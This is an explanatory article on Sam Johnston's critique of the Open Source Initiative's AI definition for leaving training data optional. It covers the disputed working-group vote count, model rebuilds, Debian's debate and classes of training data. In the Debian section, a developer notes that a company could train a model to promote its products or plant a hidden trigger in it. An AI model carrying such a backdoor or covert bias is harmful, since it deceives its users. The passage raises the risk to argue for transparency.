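# Sam Johnston's critique of the Open Source AI Definition on training data

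## What does the Open Source AI Definition require, and how was training data left optional?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets the criteria for an artificial intelligence system to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the system's code and the numbers it learned in training. The developer must also describe the training data (the text, images or other material the system learned from), but does not have to release all of it. Sam Johnston, a software developer and open-source advocate, argued during the drafting and afterwards that nobody can properly study or modify an AI system without its training data. He thought OSI was applying the name "open source" to systems that did not deserve it.

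OSI has standing here because it has maintained the Open Source Definition (OSD), its criteria for open-source software, since 1998. The second point of the OSD requires developers to supply source code, the text that programmers write, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". A scrambled version that runs but that nobody can work on does not qualify. The preferred form is easy to identify for ordinary software but much harder for AI, because programmers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Instead, a training program processes data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. When OSI started on the problem, nobody could clearly say what the preferred form of an AI system was, according to its list of frequently asked questions, Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

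### The text of version 1.0

The final text, which the Open Source Initiative adapted in part from the older Free Software Definition, rests on four freedoms. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. Access to the preferred form for modification is a precondition of all this, and for machine learning that form has three elements:

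- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system".
- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other configuration settings.

The developer must provide data information in three parts. The first is a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must state where the data came from, what it covers, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The second is a list of all publicly available training data and where to find it. The third is a list of any data sets that other organisations supply, whether free or paid, with directions for getting them.

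None of those three parts requires a developer to release a data set. OSI's FAQ is stricter than the definition. In it, OSI sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows and writes that data anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared". The definition does apply the same requirements to a model or a set of weights released alone, so a company that publishes weights without the data information and the training code cannot call them "Open Source weights".

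The Open Source Initiative (OSI) settled the data clause late in the drafting. In draft 0.0.8, from spring 2024, it asked for enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The draft's checklist made training data sets optional, though OSI said it would appreciate their inclusion. Draft 0.0.9 kept the phrase "same or similar data", as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded in *27th August 2024* when the draft came out. One participant in the forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition* declined to endorse the draft because they found the notion of data information "weak and underspecified". In release candidate 1, *The Open Source AI Definition*, OSI dropped the phrase and turned a list of examples into a list of things the developer must supply. These included a "detailed description" of the data, which OSI changed to a "complete"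 description in version 1.0.

Most of Johnston's detailed criticism addresses draft 0.0.9 and release candidate 1, so these changes affect how much of it is still relevant. The complaint that "similar data" is too loose no longer applies, but the complaint that a description of data is no substitute for the data applies to every version.

### Johnston and his texts

Johnston is an Australian technology executive who has worked at Google, Equinix, Citrix and DXC Technology, according to his FOSDEM biography, *Sam Johnston* (2025). He sits on the board of Kwaai, a volunteer AI research lab, and leads its work on pAI-OS, a "personal artificial intelligence operating system" meant to let people use AI while keeping control of their data. He had attempted a project similar to OSI's in 2009, when he proposed bringing his Open Cloud Principles, which he had modelled on the OSD, under OSI. He also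 had a stake in the outcome, complaining in his September essay *The Missing Third Leg* (2024) that pAI-OS would have to compete with products "quasi-legitimately claiming to be Open Source AI".

He made his case against the drafts in that essay and in a series of posts on OSI's forum, also from September 2024. Copies of the forum show him as "samj" or "anon18632855". After the release, Johnston published essays on medical AI, federated learning and data dependencies in November 2024. He then published "The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition" in the online magazine The New Stack around the start of December. In January 2025, as convenor of a new group called the Open Source Alliance, he published a draft Open Weight Definition for models released without their data.

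### How OSI took the vote

The board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had set October 2024 as the deadline for the definition. OSI explains in its final report on the process that partner organisations had objected to a longer timetable because companies were already abusing the term and European regulators might write their own definition. OSI hired the firm Do Big Good to run the consultation, and Mer Joyce led the work. The firm specialises in "co-design", a family of methods for making decisions with the people they affect.

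By early 2024, months of general debate about data had kept returning to the same arguments, so OSI and Joyce convened four working groups, each to examine one system its makers called open: Llama 2, a language model from Meta; Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; BLOOM, from an open-science project; and OpenCV, a computer-vision library. Each group had six to ten members, according to OSI's final report, and worked through a list of components such as inference code (the code that runs a finished model), model parameters and training data sets. Members could record up to four votes for each component, one for each freedom they thought impossible to exercise without it.

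Joyce's *Report on working group recommendations* (2024), which she posted to the forum in March, describes how she counted the votes. She added up each component's votes across all groups and all four freedoms, then calculated the mean number of votes per component. She graded a component "required" if its total was at least twice the mean, and "maybe" if it was between the mean and one and a half times the mean. Training data sets were graded "maybe", as were testing data sets, usage documentation and research papers.

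Even with correct arithmetic, this way of counting is flawed. A definition that has to protect each of four freedoms should treat a component as necessary if people need it for even one of them. Adding the freedoms together instead favors components that matter a little to all four over those that are vital for study but irrelevant to use. Training data is the obvious candidate for the second kind.

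A "maybe" also didn't have to count as a "no". Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris and a member of the Llama 2 group, asked whether the middle grades would count as required. Joyce replied that she had drawn the line below "likely required" for draft 0.0.6 because there was "a pretty big drop-off" in votes there and it "felt like a reasonable place". OSI calls the line arbitrary in its final report.

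### Twenty votes or twenty-eight

Nobody publicly checked the vote totals until September 2024, when OSI staff opened the forum thread *We heard you* to ask members for fewer repetitive posts. Johnston replied that 16 experts had cast 27 votes for training data. Nick, a staff member, answered that the total was 20, which counted as a "maybe", and called Joyce's statistics "pretty solid". Johnston then recounted the votes by hand from the groups' published reports and got 28.

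| Votes for training data sets | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia group | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenCV group | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM group | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Johnston's count | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |
| OSI's count | 1 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

The gap of eight came from the Llama 2 group. Only its members could vote minus one, for "not necessary", as well as plus one, and the tally added all four groups together. A minus-one from the Llama 2 group thus cancelled a vote that someone in the BLOOM or OpenCV group had cast about a different system. If the minus-ones account for the whole gap, the Llama 2 group subtracted eight votes from training data's total and added three. Johnston called this a "superpower" to erase other people's votes.

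OSI conceded the point. After talking to Joyce and to Stefano Maffulli, OSI's director, Nick wrote in *We heard you* that "Sam's analysis is correct" and apologised for the mistake. Joyce explained that the organisers had removed the negative votes after the Llama 2 group because they made voting more complicated, and "it's really no more than that". The minus-ones should have counted as zeros. Johnston accepted this in his reply in *We heard you*, saying the error made more sense with the added context, and apologised for having pushed so hard.

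OSI and Johnston disagree about how much the correction changes. In its final report to the board, OSI calls the minus-one option an oversight and writes that it removed those votes, tabulated the data again and ended up "with the same results". It gives no new figures. After the correction, Johnston commented on Maffulli's post for the Open Source Initiative, *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, that the vote "was misinterpreted and demands the data".

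OSI seems to be right on the narrow question of whether training data scored as a "maybe". The corrected scores Johnston published for 27 components have a mean of 19.6 votes, which puts the "maybe" band between 19.6 and 29.4. Training data got 28 votes, near the top of that band. Johnston had argued that merging training and testing data would add four votes and make the result "required", but that category starts at twice the mean, and 32 votes would reach it only if the mean were 16 or lower.

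Johnston also argued that training data now outscored "training, validation and testing code" by 28 votes to 25, even though OSI required the code. These totals are not comparable, because the 28 votes come from four working groups and the 25 from only two. *Report from BLOOM working group* shows that the BLOOM group voted on the code as a single item, whereas *Report from Pythia working group* lists training, test and validation code in separate rows. The Llama 2 group also split them. The Pythia and Llama 2 groups together cast 13 votes for training code, which Johnston listed as a separate component. Adding those to the 25 gives 38.

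In *We heard you*, Johnston used k-means clustering to find cut-offs less arbitrary than Joyce's. The method sorts numbers into however many groups the analyst chooses, so that each number lies close to the average of its group. With two groups, training data falls under "yes". With three it is a "maybe" again, and with four or five it is "lean yes". Johnston preferred two because the decision was binary and because he saw a "large cliff" in the scores. That drop is hard to find, since the two-group split falls between components with 22 votes and one with 19, a smaller gap than several others further up the list. The split would also require every developer of open-source AI to publish a research paper. Still, the clustering shows that a reasonable analyst could have put training data on either side of the line.

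### The charge against Meta

Two of the eight people OSI lists in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, which does not disclose the training data for its Llama models and markets them as open source over OSI's objections. Johnston wrote that one of the two, a lawyer, had "voted against requiring data every time". Another forum member proposed recording as a formal concern that Meta had exploited the weaknesses of the process. Johnston replied only that this was "one conclusion you could draw". In *The Missing Third Leg*, he wrote that he was starting to see the process as "the result of corporate capture" by sponsors such as Cisco and Google.

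The published votes do little to support the charge against Meta. Joyce deliberately put one or two of each system's creators or advisers in the group examining it, and EleutherAI had three people in the Pythia group. No one has produced evidence that Meta's employees asked for the minus-one option or knew that the other groups would lack it. The phrase "every time" is also doubtful, because OSI's count and Johnston's both show six votes for training data under "modify", which rules out a minus-one there unless the tallies also differ in some other way.

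By Johnston's figures, Zacchiroli, who wanted OSI to require training data, cast 49 minus-one votes across all components, more than the rest of the group combined. Johnston remarked that Zacchiroli had inadvertently done the most damage to his own cause. This looks like the result of a badly designed ballot rather than a plan.

### A vote, a hypothesis or a political decision

Maffulli replied that the critics had mistaken the purpose of the vote. The process "was not supposed to be democratic", he wrote in the *We heard you* thread; OSI had designed it to be inclusive and to represent a wide range of interests. He agreed that the groups had reached no consensus on training data, and said their split had supplied only a working hypothesis, which was that OSI would require full details about the data and the code for training and data processing, but not the data itself. The questions were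 then which systems would qualify and whether any of them would be an embarrassment.

OSI tested this between May and July 2024, when volunteers reviewed thirteen systems. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Maffulli considered the hypothesis confirmed, although he acknowledged that the exercise was small. He also reported that the developers in the review who release their training and data-processing code also release their data sets.

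This test is weaker support than it sounds. Most of the volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documentation. If the developers who publish their code also tend to publish their data, a rule requiring both would have sorted the sample much as the definition did, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. It could show that the definition excluded Llama 2, but it did not examine whether anyone can study or modify a system without its data.

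Besides disputing the count, Johnston did not think any vote could settle a technical question ("you can't vote butter out of a pound cake"). He wanted OSI to follow the "rough consensus" principle of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under that principle, a majority can override an objection only after the group has considered it and found that other issues outweigh it. He was not wholly consistent, since after finding that the tallies favoured him, he also offered to respect the vote if OSI would do the same.

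Zacchiroli took a position between the two. He had always voted that people need training data to study and to modify a system, and months earlier he had warned OSI that the result was closer to an even split than to a consensus. He asked OSI to stop attributing its decision to the working groups, but he found the argument over votes mostly a distraction. He considered leaving the data out "a political decision" that OSI was entitled to make. He objected mainly to the name. In a comment on the news site LWN (2024) that November, he recalled having "battled" for separate "open weight" and "open source" labels, or for graded levels of openness. OSI nonetheless lists him among those who endorsed version 1.0.

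OSI has not fully done what Zacchiroli asked. Its FAQ for version 1.0 still relies on the working groups, which it says suggested that the code for training and for processing data was "more important for modifying the AI system" than access to the data, and it doesn't mention the counting error. The claim about modifying still holds after the count is corrected. Training data received six votes under the freedom to modify from all four groups combined, while in the BLOOM group alone five members voted for training code and four for data preprocessing code.

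For the freedom to study, however, the BLOOM group gave training data five votes, as many as it gave either kind of code, and the Pythia group gave it four. Those were the most votes each group gave any component under any freedom. Both groups therefore judged training data to be as necessary for studying a system as everything OSI later required.

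## Can people study and modify an AI system without its training data?

Johnston's central argument does not depend on how anyone voted. It runs as follows:

1. Open-source AI must give everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system.
2. Nobody can study a model fully, or modify it in any way they like, without the data it learned from.
3. A description of the data cannot stand in for the data.
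4. A definition that accepts a description therefore promises freedoms it does not secure.

OSI accepts the first premise but disputes the next two, and much depends on how deep a modification has to go. In an October 2024 post, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, Johnston quoted the industry analyst Stephen O'Grady, who had concluded that the draft could not guarantee the right "to study the full system or modify it deeply". Anyone with a model's weights can change it to some extent by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. Johnston called it a "sleight of hand" to equate that with the freedom to modify, because a right to make only some changes falls short of that freedom.

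He also makes a weaker claim about use and sharing, that people can run a model and pass it on without its data but cannot check what went into it. In *Open Weights or Open Source AI?* (2024) he compared this to eating food without knowing the ingredients. In the forum thread on *The Missing Third Leg* he called the draft "basically freeware for AI". Freeware is software that people can run free of charge but cannot inspect, and some organisations forbid their staff to rely on it. However, a company that rejects a model because it distrusts the contents is still free to use it, though it has a good reason not to.

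### Would OSI accept Whisper?

Johnston's main example in *The Missing Third Leg* was Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, which he had used to transcribe 18 of OSI's public meetings about the definition. OpenAI released Whisper's code and weights under the MIT License, which OSI approves, but did not release the training data. Johnston called it "exactly the kind of Open Source-ish AI the OSI seeks to certify".

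Johnston's own account of Whisper contradicts this. He noted that OpenAI had also withheld the code for collecting the data and preparing it for training. The Open Source Initiative required that code in release candidate 1, which followed shortly after his post, and kept the requirement in version 1.0. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) announced the release of only "models and inference code". They described in prose how they filtered 680,000 hours of audio (Johnston gives the figure as 800,000), but said only that it came from recordings paired with transcripts on the internet. Whisper therefore fails the definition's code requirement and very probably its data information requirement as well.

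The subtitles OpenAI released from 64 clips of *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* are test data, though Johnston also mocked the release as if they were a tiny sample of the training data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "meanwhile"* lists the clips as a test set, and OpenAI explains in the notes for the folder containing the subtitles that the files are there to help others replicate the evaluation.

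If OpenAI published Whisper's missing code and a complete description of the training recordings, but not the recordings themselves, Whisper might qualify as open source under the definition, provided someone could build an equivalent system from that material. Johnston doubted that anyone could. Replying to OSI in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, he repeated another forum member's challenge to demonstrate that training with and without the original data would "produce the same model weights".

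### A rebuild from other data

In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) have since run something close to this experiment. They gathered 3 million hours of English audio from the public internet, filtered it to 1 million, and trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters using Whisper's architecture. OpenAI had not published its training or data-processing code, so they wrote their own. Their medium-sized model got 12.8% of words wrong on short recordings and 11.0% on long ones, compared with 12.4% and 10.5% for the Whisper model of the same size. Their best model trails large-v2, the Whisper version Johnston used, by half a percentage point on short recordings.

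This is good evidence for OSI, because Ngo and colleagues came close with less to work with than the definition would have given them. Johnston could fairly say in September 2024 that nobody had shown such a rebuild, but the objection is weaker now. His demand for identical weights was also too strict, because the definition asks for an equivalent system. OSI points out in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that even a system's creators struggle to replicate a training run.

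Results on individual tests differ more than the averages do. The medium-sized rebuild beat Whisper by 1.9 points on CallHome, a set of telephone conversations, but did worse by 3.2 points on CHiME-6, a set of dinner party recordings. The rebuild also handles only English, whereas Whisper's training data included 117,000 hours of audio in 96 other languages. Speech recognition is a favourable case because the internet has a huge supply of recordings with transcripts. Someone rebuilding a model trained on hospital scans would have no such supply.

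Rebuilding a model from other data also makes controlled comparison impossible. Ngo and colleagues were not certain why their larger models lagged behind Whisper, but suggested too little tuning or a difference in the amount of data. An academic researcher had described this problem in reply to Johnston's post. If a scientist changes Whisper's training method, trains on different recordings and gets a better result, nobody can tell whether the improvement came from the method or the recordings.

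The choice of recordings can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When Ngo and colleagues removed transcripts with repeated lines, their smallest model's error rate on short recordings fell from 37.2% to 22.7%. That result also supports OSI's position, because the gain came from a filter, and the definition requires developers to publish their filters as code.

### Changing what a model knows

Johnston's second example, in *Open Weights or Open Source AI?*, compares Meta's Llama with a model trained on Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages dating back to 2008. A developer with the Common Crawl model could study what sexual content the archive contains, filter it out, retrain the model "(not just fine-tune)" and share the result as a language model for libraries. With Llama, the developer could only fine-tune.

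The Open Source Initiative (OSI) writes in its FAQ that training data is not what researchers and practitioners "necessarily use" when they modify a trained model. Some critics think OSI still asks for too much. They argue that developers evidently do not need even the training code, because they have made thousands of derivatives of Llama with new capabilities. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, recorded this argument in a presentation on the definition.

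Johnston told OSI that data is "the only form for making many/most modifications". "Most" looks wrong if one counts the changes people actually make, but "many" is defensible, and removing knowledge is the clearest example of a change that needs the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did roughly what Johnston had imagined, but with a hazardous area of biology instead of sexual content. They filtered the topic out of a large body of text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. The models kept their other abilities. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the topic by fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. O'Brien and colleagues also quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's capabilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them.

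*DETER* (2026) reports further evidence for this. When researchers filtered the training text and also actively suppressed a topic during training, the model's knowledge of that topic was harder to restore than after filtering alone. Only someone who can run the original training, or a close substitute, can make this kind of change.

Johnston is right that retraining allows changes that fine-tuning does not. But his comparison is weak evidence against OSI's definition, because Llama does not meet it. Version 1.0 would require a developer who trained a model on Common Crawl to publish the filtering and training code and say where to get the archive, so the libraries could have their model under that definition too. Johnston needs an example of a system that meets the definition even though some of its training data is unavailable.

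When some training data is unavailable, OSI proposes a fork, a separate version that other developers build and maintain. They would take the code and the data information, leave out the data they cannot get, and retrain on the rest. Johnston replied in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* that nobody can remove data they do not have. Taken literally, this is mistaken, because developers can retrain on the public portion without having the rest.

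He has a better point about finer changes. If a hospital withholds its scans and a thousand of them are mislabeled, an outsider cannot correct those thousand and keep the others. The fork may also be much weaker than the original. In its October 2024 post *How we passed the AI conundrums*, the Open Source Initiative defends its position by arguing that freely shareable data is "a tiny fraction" of what powerful systems need. If so, forks trained only on such data will often fall well short of the original.

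OSI says in the same post that a fork "will be slightly different". Its example is a system that recognises bone cancer, which other developers would rebuild with their own X-ray images. OSI offers no test showing that the difference would be slight. It also imagines those developers receiving an anonymised sample of the original data, which the definition does not require anyone to provide. Carlo Piana, an OSI board member, was more tentative in comments to The New Stack for *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). He said the definition left room for change because people are still working out what it takes to modify a language model.

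### Studying a model

Johnston's argument is stronger on the freedom to study, where the Open Source Initiative (OSI) nearly agrees with him. Its FAQ calls training data "important for studying modern machine learning systems" and denies only that people need it to modify them. When OSI made a similar concession in September 2024, Johnston answered that data essential to one of the four freedoms must be required. OSI in effect replies that a detailed description lets users understand the biases of data they cannot see. A description can partly do this, but users have to trust that the developer noticed and reported the biases.

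Whether researchers need the training data to study a model depends on their question. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, examined the kinds of conclusions scientists draw from language models. They found that the weights and the code to run them are enough to measure what a model does and compare it with others. For research into a model's internal mechanisms, the weights are enough only "sometimes", and researchers may also need the training data or training code.

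Without the training data, the hardest questions to answer are those about where a model's behaviour came from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. A user can check a factual claim against the document it may have come from, or find out whether an apparently original phrase is a copy. The tool works on the OLMo models, whose developers released all their training data, and no description of that data could replace the text the tool searches. The same developers write in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) that weights alone are "not sufficient to support diverse forms of research", and they say fully open models have made it possible to study how models memorise text. However, they are comparing fully open models with those that release only weights, and OSI requires considerably more than weights.

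Researchers can also infer a limited amount about training data from a model's weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to search public web text for documents that would produce a similar change. On a news classification task, a model trained on those documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and a target benchmark of 88%. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several sources. In the best case, which used the small, old model BERT, their estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

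Both methods need the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so they do not recover the much larger set of original training data. Morris and colleagues recovered useful substitutes for training data. These may help someone modify a model, but they cannot show an auditor what data the developer used.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) sometimes claims more for open-source AI than its definition guarantees. On a page about open weights, it writes that the openness of open-source AI "enables complete reproducibility, thorough bias audits" and improvements by the community. But outsiders cannot completely reproduce a system if its developer has withheld some of the data.

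### Source code, compilers and Emacs

The dispute is partly about whether training data is a model's source code. The Open Source Initiative says it is not, and contrasts AI with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Programmers write the kernel's source code, can read it, and can reliably rebuild the working program from it. A language model picks up its behaviour in training, often in ways its makers cannot predict or explain. Johnston thinks the comparison with software holds well enough. He says developers select, filter and de-duplicate the "source" and then "compile" it into a "binary", the model.

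OSI is right that training data differs in the ways it lists from a program that someone wrote line by line, but people might still need the data to study and modify an AI system. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, warns that these systems cross the line between data and code so easily that the old rule allowing a free program to rely on proprietary data is no longer safe.

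In *How we passed the AI conundrums*, OSI argues that an AI system which relies partly on unshareable data is in the same position as Emacs, a text editor, running on Apple's macOS. Emacs is open source even though it depends there on proprietary system libraries (ready-made code that many programs share) and a proprietary compiler. Users can study all of Emacs, though not macOS.

In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, Johnston called this a false analogy, because training data shapes what a model does in a way that a system library does not shape Emacs. He seems to be right. The source code of Emacs is complete without macOS, and a programmer can change any part of the editor and move it to another system. The withheld data, by contrast, has already shaped the weights, and nobody can replace it with free data without retraining the model. OSI's position is also awkward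 because OSI calls comparisons between AI and software "rarely productive" in its FAQ, when explaining why the definition requires training code although the older Open Source Definition never required compilers.

### Debian's unfinished debate

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, took up the same question in spring 2025. Its main archive admits only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which OSI's Open Source Definition is based on. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a general resolution, which the project's developers vote on, declaring that a model does not meet the guidelines if it comes "without original training data or program". Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight developers who seconded the proposal.

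Sam Hartman (2025) disagreed in *Proposal Alternative*. He argued that training is so expensive that people often prefer to modify the model itself, and he doubted that developers would start from the original data even if they had it. But he added that nothing counts as the preferred form if the original developers keep a better one to themselves. A company that returns to its private data to train each new version would fail this test, and publishing a description of the data, as OSI's definition allows, would not obviously help.

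In *Draft: Proposal Alternative*, Aigars Mahinovs (2025) borrowed directly from OSI and suggested treating the data information as the real source code and the data as an "intermediate build artifact", like the temporary files a computer generates while compiling a program. But a computer can regenerate those files from the source, whereas nobody can regenerate a data set from its description. Mahinovs acknowledged that his approach might not allow a fully reproducible rebuild. When Mahinovs stated in the discussion that training data is not source code, Wouter Verhelst (2025) replied that this was "opinion, not fact."

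Another developer made the fullest case for requiring the data, in *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). The developer wrote that weights are enough for some modifications, but that source code should also let people see how a program was made, and weights do not show how its makers chose to label the data. The message also gave concrete examples of Johnston's worry about unknown ingredients. A company could train a model to praise its own products, or plant a hidden trigger that changes the model's answers. If outsiders had the data, they would at least have a chance of finding the tampering and retraining a smaller model without it. Otherwise they would have to reverse-engineer the weights, which is far harder.

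The developers never voted. Zhou withdrew the proposal in early May, writing that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Russ Allbery (2025), in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, agreed and said that many people, himself included, had thought the matter through less thoroughly than they had believed. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew his alternative on 8 May; it had not attracted enough seconders anyway.

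That November, Pappacoda (2025), one of Zhou's seconders, gave a talk called *why you cannot apt install an llm yet* ("apt install" is Debian's command for installing software). Pappacoda said that large language models are currently too big for Debian to retrain, but pointed out that many AI models are not large language models. Debian's developers voted on AI in August 2026, but only on the use of language models in Debian's own work (*General Resolution*, 2026). They rejected a ban, and left open whether a model without its training data can be free software.

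## Which training data did Johnston want released, and was that practicable?

Johnston did not ask developers to publish all their training data under open licences. He wanted them to train on data that anyone else could also get without paying. That would allow two of the four classes of training data in the FAQ, where the Open Source Initiative (OSI) treats each class differently:

| Class | What it covers | What the FAQ asks of the developer |
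|---|---|---|
| Open | Data anyone may copy, change and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data anyone may inspect while it stays available | Say where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data available from third parties, sometimes for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data the developer cannot pass on, such as personal records | Describe it in detail |

The description of unshareable data should let a hospital build a data set with the same structure from its own patients' records. OSI compares obtainable data to a part that people must buy to build an open hardware design.

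### Must developers share the data they can share?

OSI often describes the definition as if it contained the FAQ's rule on open data. In *How we passed the AI conundrums*, it lists "all the data that can be made available legally" among what a developer must supply. Maffulli's 2025 slides, *Open Source and AI*, include the "actual training dataset" with the footnote "when legally possible".

Version 1.0 does not require developers to release the training data, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) also notes. A company could therefore keep a data set private even if it owned every item, as long as it described the data well enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

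Before the release, OSI admitted in its October 2024 announcement, *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, that it had not made clear the rule "if you can share the data you must". It said it would look for better wording, but the final text still lacks the rule.

Johnston objected that month to OSI's habit of citing its FAQ to answer criticism. In *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, he wrote that the FAQ has "absolutely no bearing on the normative definition", meaning the binding text. He was discussing the legal status of weights, but the objection applies equally to data. OSI says it will review legal documents, not individual AI systems, so it would not rule against a developer who met the definition and ignored the FAQ.

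### The public-data compromise

Johnston proposed his own rule in the same post: "Require training datasets but accept Open Access data". He would have preferred open licences, but thought insisting on them would exclude too much. Common Crawl, for example, cannot license the web pages in its archive because other people own the copyright. Under his rule, developers could train on open and public data but not on obtainable or unshareable data.

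Karsten Wade, a consultant on open-source communities, drafted a proposal based on the same idea. *Proposal to achieve consensus for the 1.0 release* (2024), posted under the name quaid, suggested that version 1.0 should cover only open and public data. OSI could return to the other two classes in version 1.1. Wade argued that OSI could loosen a strict definition later but could never tighten a loose one. In All Things Open's *Consensus and the Open Source AI Definition*, he explained the principle that a group unable to resolve an objection should either extend its deadline or go ahead with the parts everyone accepts. Johnston wrote in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* that Wade's proposal would resolve "nearly all of the outstanding objections (including mine)".

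Wade had earlier described a model trained on satellite images that anyone can download free from a government server but nobody may redistribute. Johnston's compromise would admit this model, whereas a rule requiring open licences would exclude it, however much else its developer released.

Other critics wanted more data released than Johnston, who had written that "absolutely nobody" was asking for a full release of data sets. Within a week of that claim, Barker (2024) called for "complete corresponding training data under an open license" in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*. Pillay (2025), in *Open Data For Accountability*, proposed a second version of the definition that would require full publication.

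### Johnston's reasons for accepting public data

Public data sets are often too big for a developer to distribute, but Johnston pointed out that Amazon's cloud service already hosts Common Crawl for free, so developers could link to that copy.

Johnston thought paid data would expose users to lawsuits. He expected stock-photo agencies and newspapers to sue over models trained on their work, because they earn money by controlling copies of it. He cited the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the newspaper demanded the destruction of models and training sets containing its articles. The risk of lawsuits is a poor reason to treat paid data differently from public data. Common Crawl is also full of copyrighted work, and a developer who has bought a licence to train may be safer than one who has downloaded a web archive. Johnston answered that Common Crawl's claims process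 will already have removed any material that had to go, which seems optimistic.

Johnston cited Debian as a precedent for compromise. In 2022, after two decades of resistance, its developers voted to allow non-free firmware, the low-level code that hardware needs to run, into the project's installer. "If they can stomach it to avoid irrelevance, so can we," he wrote. But Debian still calls that firmware non-free, whereas Johnston's rule would let a model trained on public data count as open source.

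Johnston also expected a strict definition to encourage new open data sets, as he thought the Open Source Definition had encouraged open-source software. Large open collections have since appeared. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduced 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Gienapp (2025), in *The German Commons*, gathered 154 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of openly licensed German. Both came out after OSI had adopted its looser definition, so such collections can evidently be built without a strict one, though a strict one might still produce more of them.

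### What happens when public data disappears?

One forum member who liked the compromise pointed out that it would not give anyone the right to redistribute public data. Debian could not host such data even in its non-free section. The member added that Common Crawl relied on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and that no court had tested this. Another member replied that Japanese law had allowed AI training on such material since 2009.

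Public data can also go offline. In the forum thread on *The Missing Third Leg*, Johnston accepted that the model would then "immediately and automatically drop out of compliance", as a Linux distribution would if the server hosting its source code failed. He planned to build a service to check that each data set was still available and unchanged. In *On the current definition of Open Source AI*, another forum member suggested that it would be enough to link to a fixed version of the data and provide a checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has changed.

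The comparison with Linux is weak. If a server fails, the licence lets anyone with a copy of the source code put it back online. Often nobody has the right to republish public data. A checksum can show that a surviving copy is genuine, but cannot restore a deleted one. A company could therefore build a product on an open-source model and see the model lose that status because someone else closed a website. OSI's definition avoids this problem by relying on a description of the data, which remains after the data has gone.

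### Medical records and other data nobody can share

OSI allows unshareable data because it wants open-source AI to exist in fields where developers cannot legally share what they train on. Medicine is its main example, since privacy law gives patients control over their records. It adds that the mechanisms protecting much Indigenous knowledge are incompatible with newer systems of ownership and sharing.

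National laws also differ. A developer may be confident that a text is in the public domain or covered by fair use at home, but cannot promise the same to a user abroad. OSI wants open-source developers to be able to train on the same kinds of data as their proprietary competitors, and argues that requiring open data would confine them to a "tiny" niche.

The niche argument mostly doesn't apply to Johnston's rule, because the rule also allows data from the public web. Differences between national laws are also less of a problem, since developers would only have to point to public data, not redistribute it. The medical argument, however, does count against his rule. OSI used it to reject Wade's proposal, replying that it had never accepted limiting open source to a few fields of use.

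A forum member gave the best answer, noting that contracts, export controls and security rules already stop many defence and aerospace developers from releasing source code. Nobody changes the definition of open source so that those developers' programs can qualify. The Open Source Definition forbids licences that exclude a field of use, but it does not guarantee that every field will have open-source software.

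Other participants thought OSI was exaggerating the problem. Researchers publish data from clinical trials, and some train models on ChEMBL, an open database, to predict the biological activity of chemicals. Johnston suggested that patients could consent to the release of their data. That would help in some cases, but a patient who lets a hospital train a model on their scan may not want strangers to download the scan.

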